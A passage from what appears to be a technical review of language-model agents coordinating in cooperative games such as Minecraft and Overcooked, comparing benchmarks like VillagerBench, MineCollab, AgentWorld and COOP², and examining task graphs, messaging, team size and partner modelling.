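Step 2 also takes a questionable shortcut. If a subtask has no listed predecessors, the code gives it those of the subtask before it in the list. Suppose a team gets the list "hunt a rabbit, cook the rabbit, pick a carrot". Cooking has to wait for the hunt, so the rule makes picking the carrot wait for it too, and an agent that could have picked the carrot straight away stands idle. Dong and colleagues justify the rule by noting that language models tend to list subtasks in causal order. That is a reasonable guess for cooking the rabbit, but picking the carrot doesn't depend on the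 hunt.

### Results from 2024

Dong and colleagues also built VillagerBench, a benchmark of 100 construction tasks with written blueprints, 100 cooking tasks (cake or rabbit stew) and 25 escape rooms, where agents may have to press switches at the same time. The main measure is completion, the share of required blocks, ingredients, actions or switches that the team got right.

Two agents using a November 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 36% of the construction work, 74% of the cooking and 73% of the escape rooms. AgentVerse, an earlier system in which the agents discuss how to divide the work, completed 30% of the cooking with the same model. In one AgentVerse game, an agent called Alice wrongly believed she had already searched a chest, and the team then made plans that relied on a bucket nobody had collected. The two systems differ in much more than the graph, so the 44-point gap in cooking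 doesn't measure the graph's contribution.

Teams of eight agents did worse than teams of four. On a difficult building task, completion rose from 35% with one agent to 47% with four, then fell to 30% with eight. On the easiest task, teams of up to four completed 100%, while a team of eight completed 67%. A long chain of dependent subtasks can explain why extra agents stop helping, but not why they lower completion. Dong and colleagues point to competition for resources and the difficulty of managing so many agents.

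Agents also did worse when they had to depend on one another. In one stew task, three agents that could all cook, mine and attack reached 57% completion. When each agent had only one of these abilities, completion dropped to 37%. If only one agent can use the furnace, the others have to wait for that agent when they need cooked food.

VillagerAgent also scored higher than ProAgent on all five Overcooked-AI layouts, with the widest relative gap in Forced Coordination (120 points against 50). But the comparison is unfair because VillagerAgent's prompt assigns a subtask to both cooks, while ProAgent controlled only one. In *ProAgent*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) averaged their agent's scores over games with five other kinds of AI partner. Controlling both cooks is a huge advantage in Forced Coordination, where neither player can serve a dish alone. The scores are evidence that GPT-4 could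 coordinate two cooks under its own control, but they don't show how it would do with a stranger.

### Checking the arrows

A language model may add an arrow because two subtasks often appear together in its training data, even if the game doesn't require that order. Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CausalMACE*, tried to remove such arrows. Their system first splits the whole task into subtasks, instead of planning a few at a time, and the model drafts the arrows with the help of some game rules. One rule is that an agent can't place a block it doesn't have. The system then negates one rule at a time and asks the model again whether the second subtask depends on the first. In simplified notation:

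effect of rule i = E(Y | R) − E(Y | R_i*)

Y is the model's answer, 1 if it finds a dependency and 0 if it doesn't. R is the original set of rules, R_i* is the same set with rule i negated, and E is the expected answer. The system averages the effects of all the rules and deletes the arrow if the average is zero.

Suppose an arrow runs from "take planks from the chest" to "place the planks". If the rules are negated so that agents can place blocks they don't have, the model should answer that the second step no longer depends on the first. Because the answer changes, the arrow stays. For an arrow from "build the door" to "plant the flowers", negating the rules should not change the answer, so the arrow is removed.

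The test is clever, but it measures how the model's answers respond to the rules in its prompt. If the list of rules is incomplete, the test can delete an arrow that the game requires. It can also delete an arrow that two rules support independently, because negating either rule leaves the other in force. The test only deletes arrows, so it can't add a dependency that the model missed in its first draft.

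To divide the work, code lists every path through the graph and assigns each agent a whole path. It picks the least busy path, meaning the one with the lowest sum of 1/d over the agents already on it, where d is how many subtasks an agent is from the start. For example, if one path has agents one and four subtasks along (a score of 1.25) and another has a single agent two subtasks along (0.5), the next agent takes the second path.

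The table shows average completion on VillagerBench.

| Task | VillagerAgent, 2 agents | CausalMACE, 2 agents | VillagerAgent, 3 agents | CausalMACE, 3 agents | CausalMACE, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 36% | 57% | 52% | 65% | 76% |
| Cooking | 74% | 79% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Escape rooms | 73% | 77% | 70% | 72% | 69% |

CausalMACE did better in every matched comparison, but it ran on GPT-4o, while the VillagerAgent figures are identical to those Dong and colleagues published for the older GPT-4, so some of the gain may come from the newer model. The escape rooms get harder as the team grows, which probably explains the drop in the last row.

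Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chai and colleagues removed parts of their own system, with six agents on the construction tasks. Completion was 58% without a graph, 61% with the model's first draft of the graph, and 76% with the checked one. The unchecked graph made the team faster, but most of the improvement in completion came from deleting bad arrows. I don't take this as proof that the method finds the true dependencies, only that the drafts contained many arrows the team did better without.

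There is little reason to ask a model for a game's rules when they are fixed and known. Li and colleagues put Minecraft's recipes and tool requirements into code. When an agent wants a diamond, the code works backwards through the items it needs, such as an iron pickaxe, iron and a stone pickaxe, and skips any the agent already has. A single agent with this code obtained a diamond in every trial, in about six minutes. Without it, the same agent made a wooden tool in 80% of trials and never made a stone one. A model is still useful for deciding who collects what, or for a goal that no recipe covers, such as building a house to match a blueprint.

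### When the graph no longer fits the game

If the planner leaves out a dependency between subtasks, the mistake usually shows up during play. For example, an agent tries to cook a rabbit it doesn't have, the game returns an error, and the planner can correct the order. An unnecessary dependency is harder to notice because it causes no error and only leaves an agent idle, which looks the same as an agent waiting for a good reason.

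If a subtask fails, the subtasks that depend on it have to wait. VillagerAgent reports the failure to the model, which can then write a replacement subtask. It is more dangerous for the model to mark a failed subtask as complete. For example, if it marks the rabbit as cooked when it is still raw, the code unlocks the next step, and the mistake surfaces only when someone tries to craft the stew.

The graph can also go out of date when a teammate does a step that nobody assigned. Suppose a person has joined the team and bakes a potato without mentioning it. VillagerAgent's code marks a subtask as done when one of its agents succeeds at it, so the potato subtask stays on the list and an agent may dig up another potato. The model's next plan could account for the baked potato, but only if the agents can see it.

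Checking the state of the game world is safer than relying on the record of who did what. The prompt in CausalMACE includes an instruction to treat a building step as complete if the right block is already in place. The code by Li and colleagues checks for items, but only in the agent's own inventory, so it misses the potato in the person's inventory.

A person's unfinished work is harder to represent because the planner can only guess what the person will do next. If it wrongly marks the potato as taken, no agent will fetch one and the stew will be delayed. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Chai and colleagues tested their systems with human players, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

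A planner can limit the damage by considering which chain of subtasks takes longest. In the example, the stew can't start until the rabbit is ready after 70 seconds, while the potato takes only 30. A person fetching the potato can be 40 seconds late without delaying the meal, but any delay with the rabbit holds it up. A cautious planner would therefore give the rabbit to an agent and leave the person the jobs with time to spare, unless the person wants to hunt. If the potato still hasn't appeared after about half a minute, an agent can fetch another with little extra work. The agent should also check for the potato again just before crafting the stew, because a player may have eaten it.

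## Agents that plan separately and coordinate by messages

If the player who baked the potato had typed "potato's done", no agent would have gone to dig up another. Agents that plan separately depend on messages like this, since nobody writes commands for the whole team and an agent in Minecraft usually can't see what its teammates are carrying.

Messages also have drawbacks. An agent may get no work done while it writes one, and the information may be out of date by the time a teammate reads it. The tests below lead to quite different conclusions about whether messaging is worthwhile, mostly because only some of the games force agents to rely on each other.

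### Conversations in MINDcraft

Agents in MINDcraft talk, mine and craft through a single set of 47 commands. An agent opens a conversation with startConversation, followed by a name and a message, and closes it with endConversation. An agent that receives a message can answer at once, ignore it, carry on with another action or talk to someone else.

Each conversation has only two participants. In a team of three, Bob doesn't hear what Andy and Jill agree on, so one of them has to open another conversation to tell him.

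A language model can write a message much faster than its character can build a wall, so two agents could fill their prompts with chat while nothing changes in the game. A program called the conversation manager prevents this. If both agents are busy with an action, such as placing blocks, it pauses the conversation until they have finished. If only one is busy, it slows the conversation down. If neither is busy, they can talk freely.

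The prompt contains recent messages and a summary of older events. The model rewrites the summary every 15 steps. White and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on crafting tasks with the full setup and with parts of it removed. The agents succeeded in 36% of tasks with the full setup, 12% without the summary, and none without communication. The last result is not very surprising, because the tasks divide the materials between the agents.

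### Cooking, crafting and building

The tasks belong to MineCollab, the benchmark that White and colleagues built on the platform. In the cooking tasks, a team gathers ingredients on a farm and prepares a meal. In the crafting tasks, agents start with different materials and must combine them into one item, such as a bookshelf. Cooking and crafting tasks give no partial credit, so a team that makes two of three dishes fails. In the construction tasks, each agent has only some of the materials for a building, and the score depends on how closely the result matches the blueprint.

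| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 16% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, after extra training | 18% | 28% | 20% |

These models are from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 could do. The small model in the last row was given extra training on successful games played by Llama 3.3 70B, and it then did better at crafting than the larger model. Some of the low scores therefore probably reflect a lack of practice with the commands rather than an inability to cooperate.

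The transcripts do contain real failures of teamwork, though. In one game, Andy, Jill and Bob had to make bread, a baked potato and a cake. Andy thought Jill was collecting the sugar cane for the cake, but Bob had all the team needed. Andy asked Jill for it, Jill replied that Andy had it, and Andy went to search for more. There was none left, and the team failed. In a construction task, one agent laid a stone floor and the others tore it up.

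### A bigger team with a bigger job

White and colleagues report that success in cooking and crafting fell from up to 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. They attribute the drop to the larger team having more to coordinate, such as who has which ingredient.

But the job seems to grow with the team. In White and colleagues' cooking examples, two agents make two dishes, three make three, and four make three or four. The researchers also say that each agent in a larger team has about the same number of actions to perform, or fewer, so the total number of actions can rise.

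With all-or-nothing scoring, a longer menu lowers the success rate even if the agents never get in each other's way. If a team has a 95% chance of completing each dish, independently of the others, it completes two dishes 90% of the time (0.95²) and five dishes 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The longer menu alone would not explain a success rate below 30% for that team. But a weaker model that completes two dishes half the time would complete five only 18% of the time, even without coordination problems. A fair test of team size would use the same menu for every team.

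One-on-one conversations probably contribute to the problem. The number of possible pairs rises from one with two agents to ten with five, and news such as "Bob has the sugar cane" may have to pass through several conversations before it reaches the agent who needs it.

### When a teammate has the recipe

Some MineCollab tasks hide instructions from one or both agents. In a cooking variant called Hell's Kitchen, one agent might have the recipe for a baked potato but have to make a cake, so it must ask its teammate for the cake recipe. According to White and colleagues, every model's performance dropped by more than 15% when agents had to communicate plans in detail.

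Their detailed results for cooking are less uniform:

| Who is missing recipes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Trained Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 92% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| One agent | 75% | 58% | 50% | 17% |
| Both agents | 67% | 83% | 33% | 0% |

In cooking, Claude did worse as more recipes were missing, but GPT-4o did best when both agents lacked them. In crafting, Claude succeeded in 86% of the tasks where both agents could see the plan and 73% of those where one couldn't, while Llama 3.3 70B succeeded in 36% of each. There were only 14 tasks of the first kind and 11 of the second. Hidden plans clearly hurt some models, but the claim that they hurt all of them looks too strong. The small model trained to copy successful games learned to cook, but apparently not to ask for a recipe.

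In one crafting game, two agents failed to coordinate after one left out a request. Andy could see the plan for a campfire and had the sticks, and Jill had the coal. Andy said they could now craft the campfire but never asked Jill for the coal. Jill, who couldn't see the plan, decided they needed charcoal and started making some.

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires this kind of exchange. Its kitchen has two halves that share only a counter. One agent can reach the ingredients, chopping board and blender, and the other can reach the pot, oven and delivery point. Only one agent knows the recipe, so it has to request each ingredient or step it can't handle itself. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions one agent must perform for the other.

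GPT-4o succeeded in 94% of games at the easiest level, 68% at level 3 and only 4% at level 6. Ten people who played through a similar interface were close to perfect at every level. Most of the models were better at responding to requests than at making the right ones. Sun and colleagues also found that models did well at the first exchange in a task and worse at later ones. When the researchers moved a later exchange to the beginning, the models handled it much better, so they had less trouble with the action itself than with keeping track of their progress through the recipe.

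### Up to twenty agents in a role-playing game

*AgentWorld*, from September 2026, has larger teams and longer tasks. Five people wrote its 100 tasks, almost half of which are for teams of three. Team members have different skills, belongings and starting points.

In the first task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have 25 rounds to make a magic staff. The staff takes five sticks and a bead, and one log makes four sticks, so the team needs two logs. The wizard has the bead but no wood. In a larger task, eight agents are spread across three regions. Lumberjacks and miners send materials to a crafter, who makes a pickaxe, while a leader coordinates them.

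The game pauses while the models generate their responses. In each round, the agents take turns. Each receives its chat history and a description of its surroundings, then uses exactly one of 13 tools. A single tool can carry out several steps; the attack tool, for example, walks the character to the enemy, fights it and picks up whatever it drops. Agents cannot see each other's observations or reasoning.

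Chat is one of the 13 tools in *AgentWorld*, so an agent that sends a message can't do anything else in that round. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), each reply has separate places for an action, a message to the team and private notes, so an agent can talk while it works. Agents there also have a clear reason to send messages, because some construction sites need two agents to build at the same moment. A finding that agents talk too much in *AgentWorld* may not carry over to a game where sending a message doesn't take the place of an action.

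The main results are below. The two middle columns use a measure explained in the next part.

| Model | Tasks completed | Contributing actions, all tasks | Contributing actions, completed tasks | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 20% | 0.125 | 0.625 | 7.5 |

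(The 0.625 for DeepSeek is calculated from the two columns to its left.)

Teams often met most of a task's requirements without completing it. Gemini's teams met 71.5% of the requirements, such as collecting five logs or keeping everyone alive, but completed only 52% of the tasks. No model completed any of the hardest 27% of tasks. On a second set of 100 harder variants, written by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini's completion rate fell to 24%, slightly below Claude Haiku's 26%.

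Three of the four models are their makers' small, cheap versions, and all four are well behind the best models of December 2026, so the 52% result does not show the limit of what language models can do in this game.

### Which actions mattered

*AgentWorld* introduces a measure called causal collaboration effectiveness, or CCE:

CCE = |C| / |T|

T is the set of all actions by all agents, including messages, and C is the set of actions that contributed to success. If the team fails, CCE is 0.

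To find C, a language model (GPT-4.1) first marks the actions that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the game round by round and judges whether each action enabled or helped with any action already marked.

In one game of the magic staff task, the agents took 27 actions. The tracing starts with the wizard crafting the staff. That needed sticks, so crafting them counts too. The sticks needed wood, so the lumberjack's deliveries to the woodworker in round 2 and to the wizard in round 4 also count. In total, 12 actions turned out to lie on a path to the staff, and the other 15 didn't:

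CCE = 12/27 = 0.444

GPT-4.1's judgements seem reasonable. A person who labelled 84 actions agreed with it on 69. Using Claude Sonnet 4 or Llama 4 Maverick as the judge instead changed the scores by about 0.05 at most and did not change the ranking of the four models.

Gemini, the best model, had an average score of 0.320, which includes a zero for every failed task. It failed 48% of its tasks, and in the ones it completed, 61% of actions contributed (0.52 × 0.609 ≈ 0.32). According to *AgentWorld*, the 0.320 means that less than a third of all actions contributed to completing the tasks, but that interpretation counts every action in a failed game as wasted, even if the team was one step from the end.

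Teams also can't reach a score of 1 in many tasks. The wizard can't craft anything until the wood arrives, but it has to use a tool in every round, and waiting counts as an action. Even a perfectly organised team would have a fair number of idle turns in a chain of dependent steps like this one. CCE is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same task than for measuring waste.

### What the messages were worth

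*AgentWorld* also tested Gemini 3 Flash without messages and in several other arrangements. It compares these results with the ordinary team's 52.0% on all 100 tasks, but most of them can't be percentages of 100 tasks. A rate of 22.9%, for instance, fits 8 tasks out of 35. Other experiments in the paper used a subset of 35 tasks, on which the ordinary team scored 54.3% in each of three runs, so 54.3% is probably the right figure for comparison.

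| Arrangement | Success | Likely number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% | 2 of 35 |
| Team with a shared plan, no messages | 17.6% | 6 of 34 |
| Team without messages | 22.9% | 8 of 35 |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% | 10 of 35 |
| Ordinary team | 54.3% | 19 of 35 |
| "Oracle" communication | 60.0% | 21 of 35, or 60 of 100 |

Messages raised the number of completed tasks from 8 to 19. Without them, a team did no better than a single agent with all the members' skills and items.

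More surprisingly, a shared plan evidently didn't replace the messages. People wrote the plan in advance, and each agent received it and carried out its part without talking. This team completed two fewer tasks than the silent team without a plan, a difference too small to show that planning did harm. *AgentWorld* offers a plausible explanation. When something goes wrong, silent agents with a fixed plan keep waiting for a delivery that isn't coming, while agents without one respond to what they see.

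In the "oracle" arrangement, one agent could read everybody's messages and coordinated the team. The gain over the ordinary team was two tasks if this test used the 35-task subset, or eight if it used all 100. The average game length and number of messages look more like those of the full set, but the improvement is modest either way. The name "oracle" is also an exaggeration, because the coordinator still knew only what its teammates chose to write.

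Across the four models, sending more messages didn't go with completing more tasks. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini and completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek sent the fewest and came last, perhaps partly because its teams didn't send a first message until about the fifth round, while the others started in the first or second. But the models differ in ability, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of messaging. *AgentWorld* suggests that GPT-5 Mini talked at the expense of acting, since messages made up 26% of its actions in failed games. But they made up at least a quarter of its actions across all its games, so the share in failed games wasn't unusual.

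### What went wrong in the messages

*AgentWorld* sorts 61 faulty messages by Gemini 3 Flash into six groups:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out of date or redundant | 23 | Asking about the sticks after the wizard has made the staff |
| Wrong role or wrong recipient | 10 | Mistaking one's own job, or asking the wrong agent for coal |
| Factual error | 9 | Confusing gold ore with gold nuggets |
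| Declaring the task finished too early | 7 | Announcing that all the jewellery is ready while a ring is still missing |
| No useful content | 7 | Offering help in general terms |
| Contradictory or pointless plan | 5 | Going to look for bowls when the rest of the team is dead |

The 100 games contained about 1,100 messages, at 11 per task, so these errors affected roughly one message in 18. Nobody measured how much each type of error hurt the team's performance. Out-of-date messages were the most common type, and some would be easy to prevent with code, for example by deleting a question from the prompt once the item has changed hands.

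An early announcement of success may be rarer but much more harmful. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents that fetch objects and put them in the right places in a household simulator. In 1% to 1.5% of runs, an agent wrongly told its teammates that the job was done. When agents could work independently, success was 74% lower in those runs, because the whole team might stop working.

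Liu and colleagues also compared runs with and without particular kinds of message. Success was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when agents made concrete requests, such as asking a teammate to pick up or check a particular object. When agents divided up rooms or broad areas of responsibility, success was barely higher if they could work independently, and lower if they had to pass objects to each other. Success was also lower when agents asked where a teammate was, but agents probably ask more questions when they are already struggling.

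### Stronger models don't always need to talk

*COOP²* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about messages, using a stronger model. Its agents gather resources and make tools in a multi-player version of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The teams worked without messages, with a leader who assigned jobs, or with a discussion in which the agents spoke in a fixed order before acting. The table shows average scores from five games each.

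| Team | No messages | Leader | Discussion in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

With GPT-5.4, silent teams scored about three times as much as teams with a leader, and four to 20 times as much as teams that took turns discussing their plans. Talking helped only teams of six that used weaker models and had a leader. Scores vary widely between games (the standard deviation for the score of 809 is 406), so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but the pattern for GPT-5.4 is clear.

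Much of the loss came from the time that discussion took. The game limited real time, including time spent thinking and talking, and three GPT-5.4 agents completed 100 steps in silence but only 54 when they discussed every plan. Their score per step also fell, from 8.2 to 3.4, so lost time doesn't explain the whole drop. According to *COOP²*, agents in the discussions tended to follow whoever had spoken first, and the team was slower to move on to more valuable resources. The agents that discussed plans did make fewer attempts to collect things without a suitable tool.

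These results fit those from *AgentWorld* if the deciding factor is how much the agents need each other. An agent in Crafter can chop its own wood and make its own pickaxe, but the wizard in *AgentWorld* can't make a staff until someone else delivers wood. The household tests support this explanation. Liu and colleagues ran the same tasks in two versions, one where agents could go anywhere and one where each had to stay in its own rooms and hand objects over. Turning off messages lowered performance in both, but much more in the second. The drop was also larger in bigger teams.

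### How many agents are enough

The household tests also isolate the effect of team size better than MineCollab does, because the job stays the same as the team grows. The team shares 60 steps, so a single agent gets all 60, while each agent in a team of five gets 12. As agents were added, performance generally rose, levelled off and then fell. Adding a second agent raised the success rate from 58% to 75% with Qwen3-VL 32B, but by only one percentage point, from 91%, with GPT-5 Mini. In teams of five using the Qwen model, the rate of duplicate grabs, where agents reach for the same object, rose to 57%.

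A fixed total is a strict test, since players in a real game don't slow down when a friend joins, but it shows whether another agent is worth its share of the computing budget. Even without a fixed total, adding agents can hurt performance. In *COOP²*, six silent GPT-5.4 agents scored about 15% less than three because they competed for the same resources and completed fewer steps in the time available (68 versus 100).

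*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) is a counterexample. It tested teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where players have to work out the rules for themselves. Teams that exchanged messages solved more than three times as many games as the same number of isolated agents, and success kept rising with team size. However, the agents' final success rate was below 1%, and when five agents had to share the budget of one, they did worse than a single agent.

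Large teams have an advantage in puzzles because every member can use a discovery about the rules, whereas a kitchen's only bucket of milk can go into just one cake. Large teams can still succeed when goods are scarce. In *AgentWorld*, 20 Gemini 3 Flash agents completed a trading task in six rounds. A large team seems to work well when each member has a separate job and knows who needs the result.

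### Deciding whether to send a message

If some messages are essential and others just interrupt people, an agent needs a way to tell them apart. Jian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, added a filter that decides when an agent may ask for help. As long as building goes smoothly, the agents don't talk at all. When an agent gets stuck, for example because it lacks a material, simple rules settle the obvious cases and a score settles most of the others:

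S = 4C + 2R + 2I − 2L − H

Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 3:

- C is how much of the building depends on the blocked step.
- R is how easily a teammate could help.
- I is how much the problem would hold up the rest of the team.
- L is how easily the agent could solve the problem alone.
- H is how badly earlier requests about the same problem have gone.

The score can range from −9 to 24. Jian and colleagues set the thresholds so that an agent deals with the problem itself at 4 or below and asks for help at 8 or above. For scores of 5 to 7, the program describes the case briefly to a language model, which decides.

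Suppose an agent has run out of planks for a piece of wall that supports a window (C = 1). A teammate within reach has some to spare (R = 2), and nobody else is waiting (I = 0). The agent has logs and a crafting table nearby (L = 2), and it hasn't asked before (H = 0). The score is 4 + 4 + 0 − 4 − 0 = 4, so it makes its own planks. If it had no way of getting wood (L = 0), the score would be 8 and it would ask the teammate for planks.

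Each request gives the item, quantity and recipient in a fixed format with no room for greetings. If the teammate can't help or doesn't answer, H goes up and the agent must wait before asking again. While waiting, it tries to solve the problem itself or works on another part of the building.

Jian and colleagues tested the filter in MINDcraft with GPT-4o, in 200 building games for teams of two or three:

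| Version | Blueprint completed | Actions | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MINDcraft | 21.5% | 184 | 78 |
| Rules only | 27.5% | 156 | 51 |
| Rules and score | 31.4% | 141 | 14 |
| Rules, score and language model | 32.8% | 134 | 11 |

The teams built more while sending a seventh as many messages. Nearly all of the improvement came from the rules and the score, which are ordinary code. When a language model judged every problem instead of only the borderline ones, completion was 30.5%, slightly lower than when no model was used.

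These games suited the filter, however, because Jian and colleagues designed them so that a quarter of the problems had an easy local solution, a quarter needed a teammate, a quarter were ambiguous, and in the last quarter asking for help was bound to fail. The gain was smaller on MINDcraft's own building tasks, from 31.1% to 35.7%. They also added the filter to VillagerAgent, using a GPT-4 model from 2023. Completion rose from 22.0% to 34.6% on specially designed tasks and from 36.5% to 42.8% on the standard ones. None of these tests used a model newer than 2024, and a stronger one might make better decisions about messages without a filter.

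Fewer messages may not be the main reason for the improvement either. When an agent doesn't ask for help, code tries to craft the missing item, then to smelt it, then to collect it nearby. Ordinary MINDcraft agents have to work out how to get the item themselves. A team with the same code and no limit on messages would have been a better comparison.

The score also depends on information that an agent might normally have to ask for. To set R, the program has to check whether a nearby teammate has planks to spare, which makes much of the conversation unnecessary. A game could also look up how many planks a human player has, but not whether the player was about to use them.

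## Inferring what a teammate is doing and changing plan in time

In a busy game, players rarely announce what they are about to do, because typing "I'll get the plates" can take longer than getting them. An agent then has to estimate what a person is doing from their movements. Researchers call this estimate a partner model. The agent also has to use the estimate, sometimes by dropping its current job and choosing another, which is called replanning. An agent can be good at making the estimate and still be bad at using it.

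### ProAgent: guess, check and correct

ProAgent, which Zhang and colleagues built in 2023, controls one cook in Overcooked-AI and exchanges no messages with the other. It follows the usual cycle of describing the kitchen, choosing a skill, checking it and carrying it out, with four additions:

1. Before picking a skill, the model writes a short analysis and guesses what the partner intends to do.
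2. If the skill turns out to be impossible, the model goes through its preconditions one by one, finds the one that failed and chooses again.
3. If the partner is in the way, ordinary code looks for another route.
4. The program compares the guess with what the partner actually did. If the guess was wrong, the program marks it as wrong in the history or replaces it with the partner's real behaviour.

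Suppose the pot holds two onions and the partner is carrying a third. The model predicts that the partner will fill the pot, so it sends its own cook for a plate. If the partner instead puts the onion on a counter and takes a plate, the model's next prompt will include that change. But its cook may be halfway to the plates by then, and the new information only affects the model's next decision.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the agent's guess about its partner helped by removing it. In the Cramped Room layout, the agent scored 204 points with the full procedure, 184 without the guess, and 100 when the model named a skill without first writing any analysis. Each soup is worth 20 points, so the written analysis added about four soups and the guess about one. The guess might help more in a layout where the cooks depend on each other.

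Zhang and colleagues also compared ProAgent with five kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning, pairing each kind with all the others. ProAgent had the highest average score on all five layouts as the first player and on three as the second. As the second player in Forced Coordination, it came fifth out of six, with 31 points against 62 for the best agent. ProAgent didn't play with any real people, but when its partners were programs trained to imitate human players, it did best on four of the five layouts.

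### Knowing the game and knowing the partner

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models understand a game and whether they understand a partner. They picked 66 tricky situations from four cooperative games and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each. One was about the state of the game, one about what the partner intended or needed, and one about the best next action for the team.

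The best model, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, answered more than 80% of the questions about the game correctly and also did well on the questions about the partner. It scored below 40% on questions about the best next action in the same situations, so it often chose the wrong job even when it was right about the kitchen and the other cook.

In actual games, how well GPT-4 Turbo did compared with trained agents depended on how much it needed to work out what its partner was thinking. Two copies of the model outscored trained agents on three of the five Overcooked-AI layouts. They scored lower in Cramped Room (173 points against 217) and Coordination Ring (140 against 191), so Agashe and colleagues overstate the result when they claim that the model matched or beat trained agents on every layout. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and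 can give only a few hints, GPT-4 Turbo scored 13 out of 25, while trained agents scored about 24. The model's score fell to 10 when the researchers removed a step in which it first interpreted its partner's last move.

The language model's one advantage in Hanabi was that it played about as well with an unfamiliar partner as with a copy of itself. It scored 13.7 with the copy and 15.0 with the unfamiliar partner. A specialist agent trained with copies of itself scored 23.7 with a copy but 11.3 with the same unfamiliar partner.

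Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses very small games, including one in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point.

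The light is useless unless both players already agree on what it means. Without an agreement, Bob guesses right half the time, so the expected score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. Removing the wall guarantees a score of 10 − 5 = 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on to mean "cat", after writing that the choice was arbitrary, and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". Both models called their own reading the usual or natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, removed the wall almost every time.

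More capable models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions solved the problem in this game but made agents too cautious in games where they needed to develop a habit together.

An object in an Overcooked kitchen can serve as a signal, as the light does. An agent may leave a plate on the counter for a person to use, and the person may see only clutter. But Hayler and colleagues didn't test Overcooked, where players can watch each other and correct a misunderstanding during the game.

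### A running estimate of the partner's job

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) describes BayesBeliefAgent, which deals with a partner changing jobs while the agent is still busy with its own. A language model chooses the agent's skills, and ordinary probability calculations track what the partner is doing. The agent plays Burrito, a version of Overcooked in which two cooks make steak and mushroom burritos. They must chop and grill the filling, boil rice, wash plates, and assemble and serve the burritos.

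The agent can see the partner's steps but not the skill behind them. It therefore keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each skill the partner might be using. The belief starts from what the partner has done so far in the game:

b(s) = (C(s) + 1) / Σ (C(s′) + 1)

C(s) is the number of times the partner seems to have completed skill s, and the sum runs over all skills. Adding 1 to every count means that no skill starts with a probability of zero. As the partner moves, the program updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

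new b(s) = η · b(s) · Π p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that a cook using skill s would take action a. The program multiplies these probabilities for up to ten of the partner's recent actions, and η rescales the results to add up to 1.

The agent doesn't know how its partner turns skills into steps, so it uses its own controller to estimate p(a | s). The more closely the partner moves as the agent would when boiling rice, the more likely the agent considers it that the partner is boiling rice. This is reasonable when both are programs that take short routes. But a person may stop to read an order or take a longer route, and the agent could mistake this for switching tasks.

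### When the agent may interrupt itself

The program gives the belief to the language model whenever it chooses a new skill. It also uses the belief to decide whether to interrupt a skill that is already under way. All of these conditions have to hold:

- The partner's actions are very unlikely (a probability below 0.04) under the skill that the agent thought most probable.
- That skill has been the most probable one for at least three updates.
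- Its probability was at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill.
- The agent hasn't interrupted itself in the last six steps.

The program runs the first test before it updates the belief, because after the update the most probable skill might already explain the new action, and the contradiction would be gone. The other conditions stop the agent from reacting to every unusual step.

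Suppose an agent is washing plates, and its partner has two possible skills, boiling rice and washing plates. The partner has completed rice twice and plates never, so the agent's starting belief is (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75 that the partner is boiling rice and (0 + 1) / 4 = 0.25 that the partner is washing plates. For three steps the partner walks down an aisle that leads to both the pot and the sink. This fits both skills equally well, so the belief stays the same. Then the partner turns toward the sink. The probabilities of that turn are invented for illustration.

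| | Boiling rice | Washing plates |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the turn | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the turn (invented) | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Belief × probability | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| Belief after the turn | 0.09 | 0.91 |

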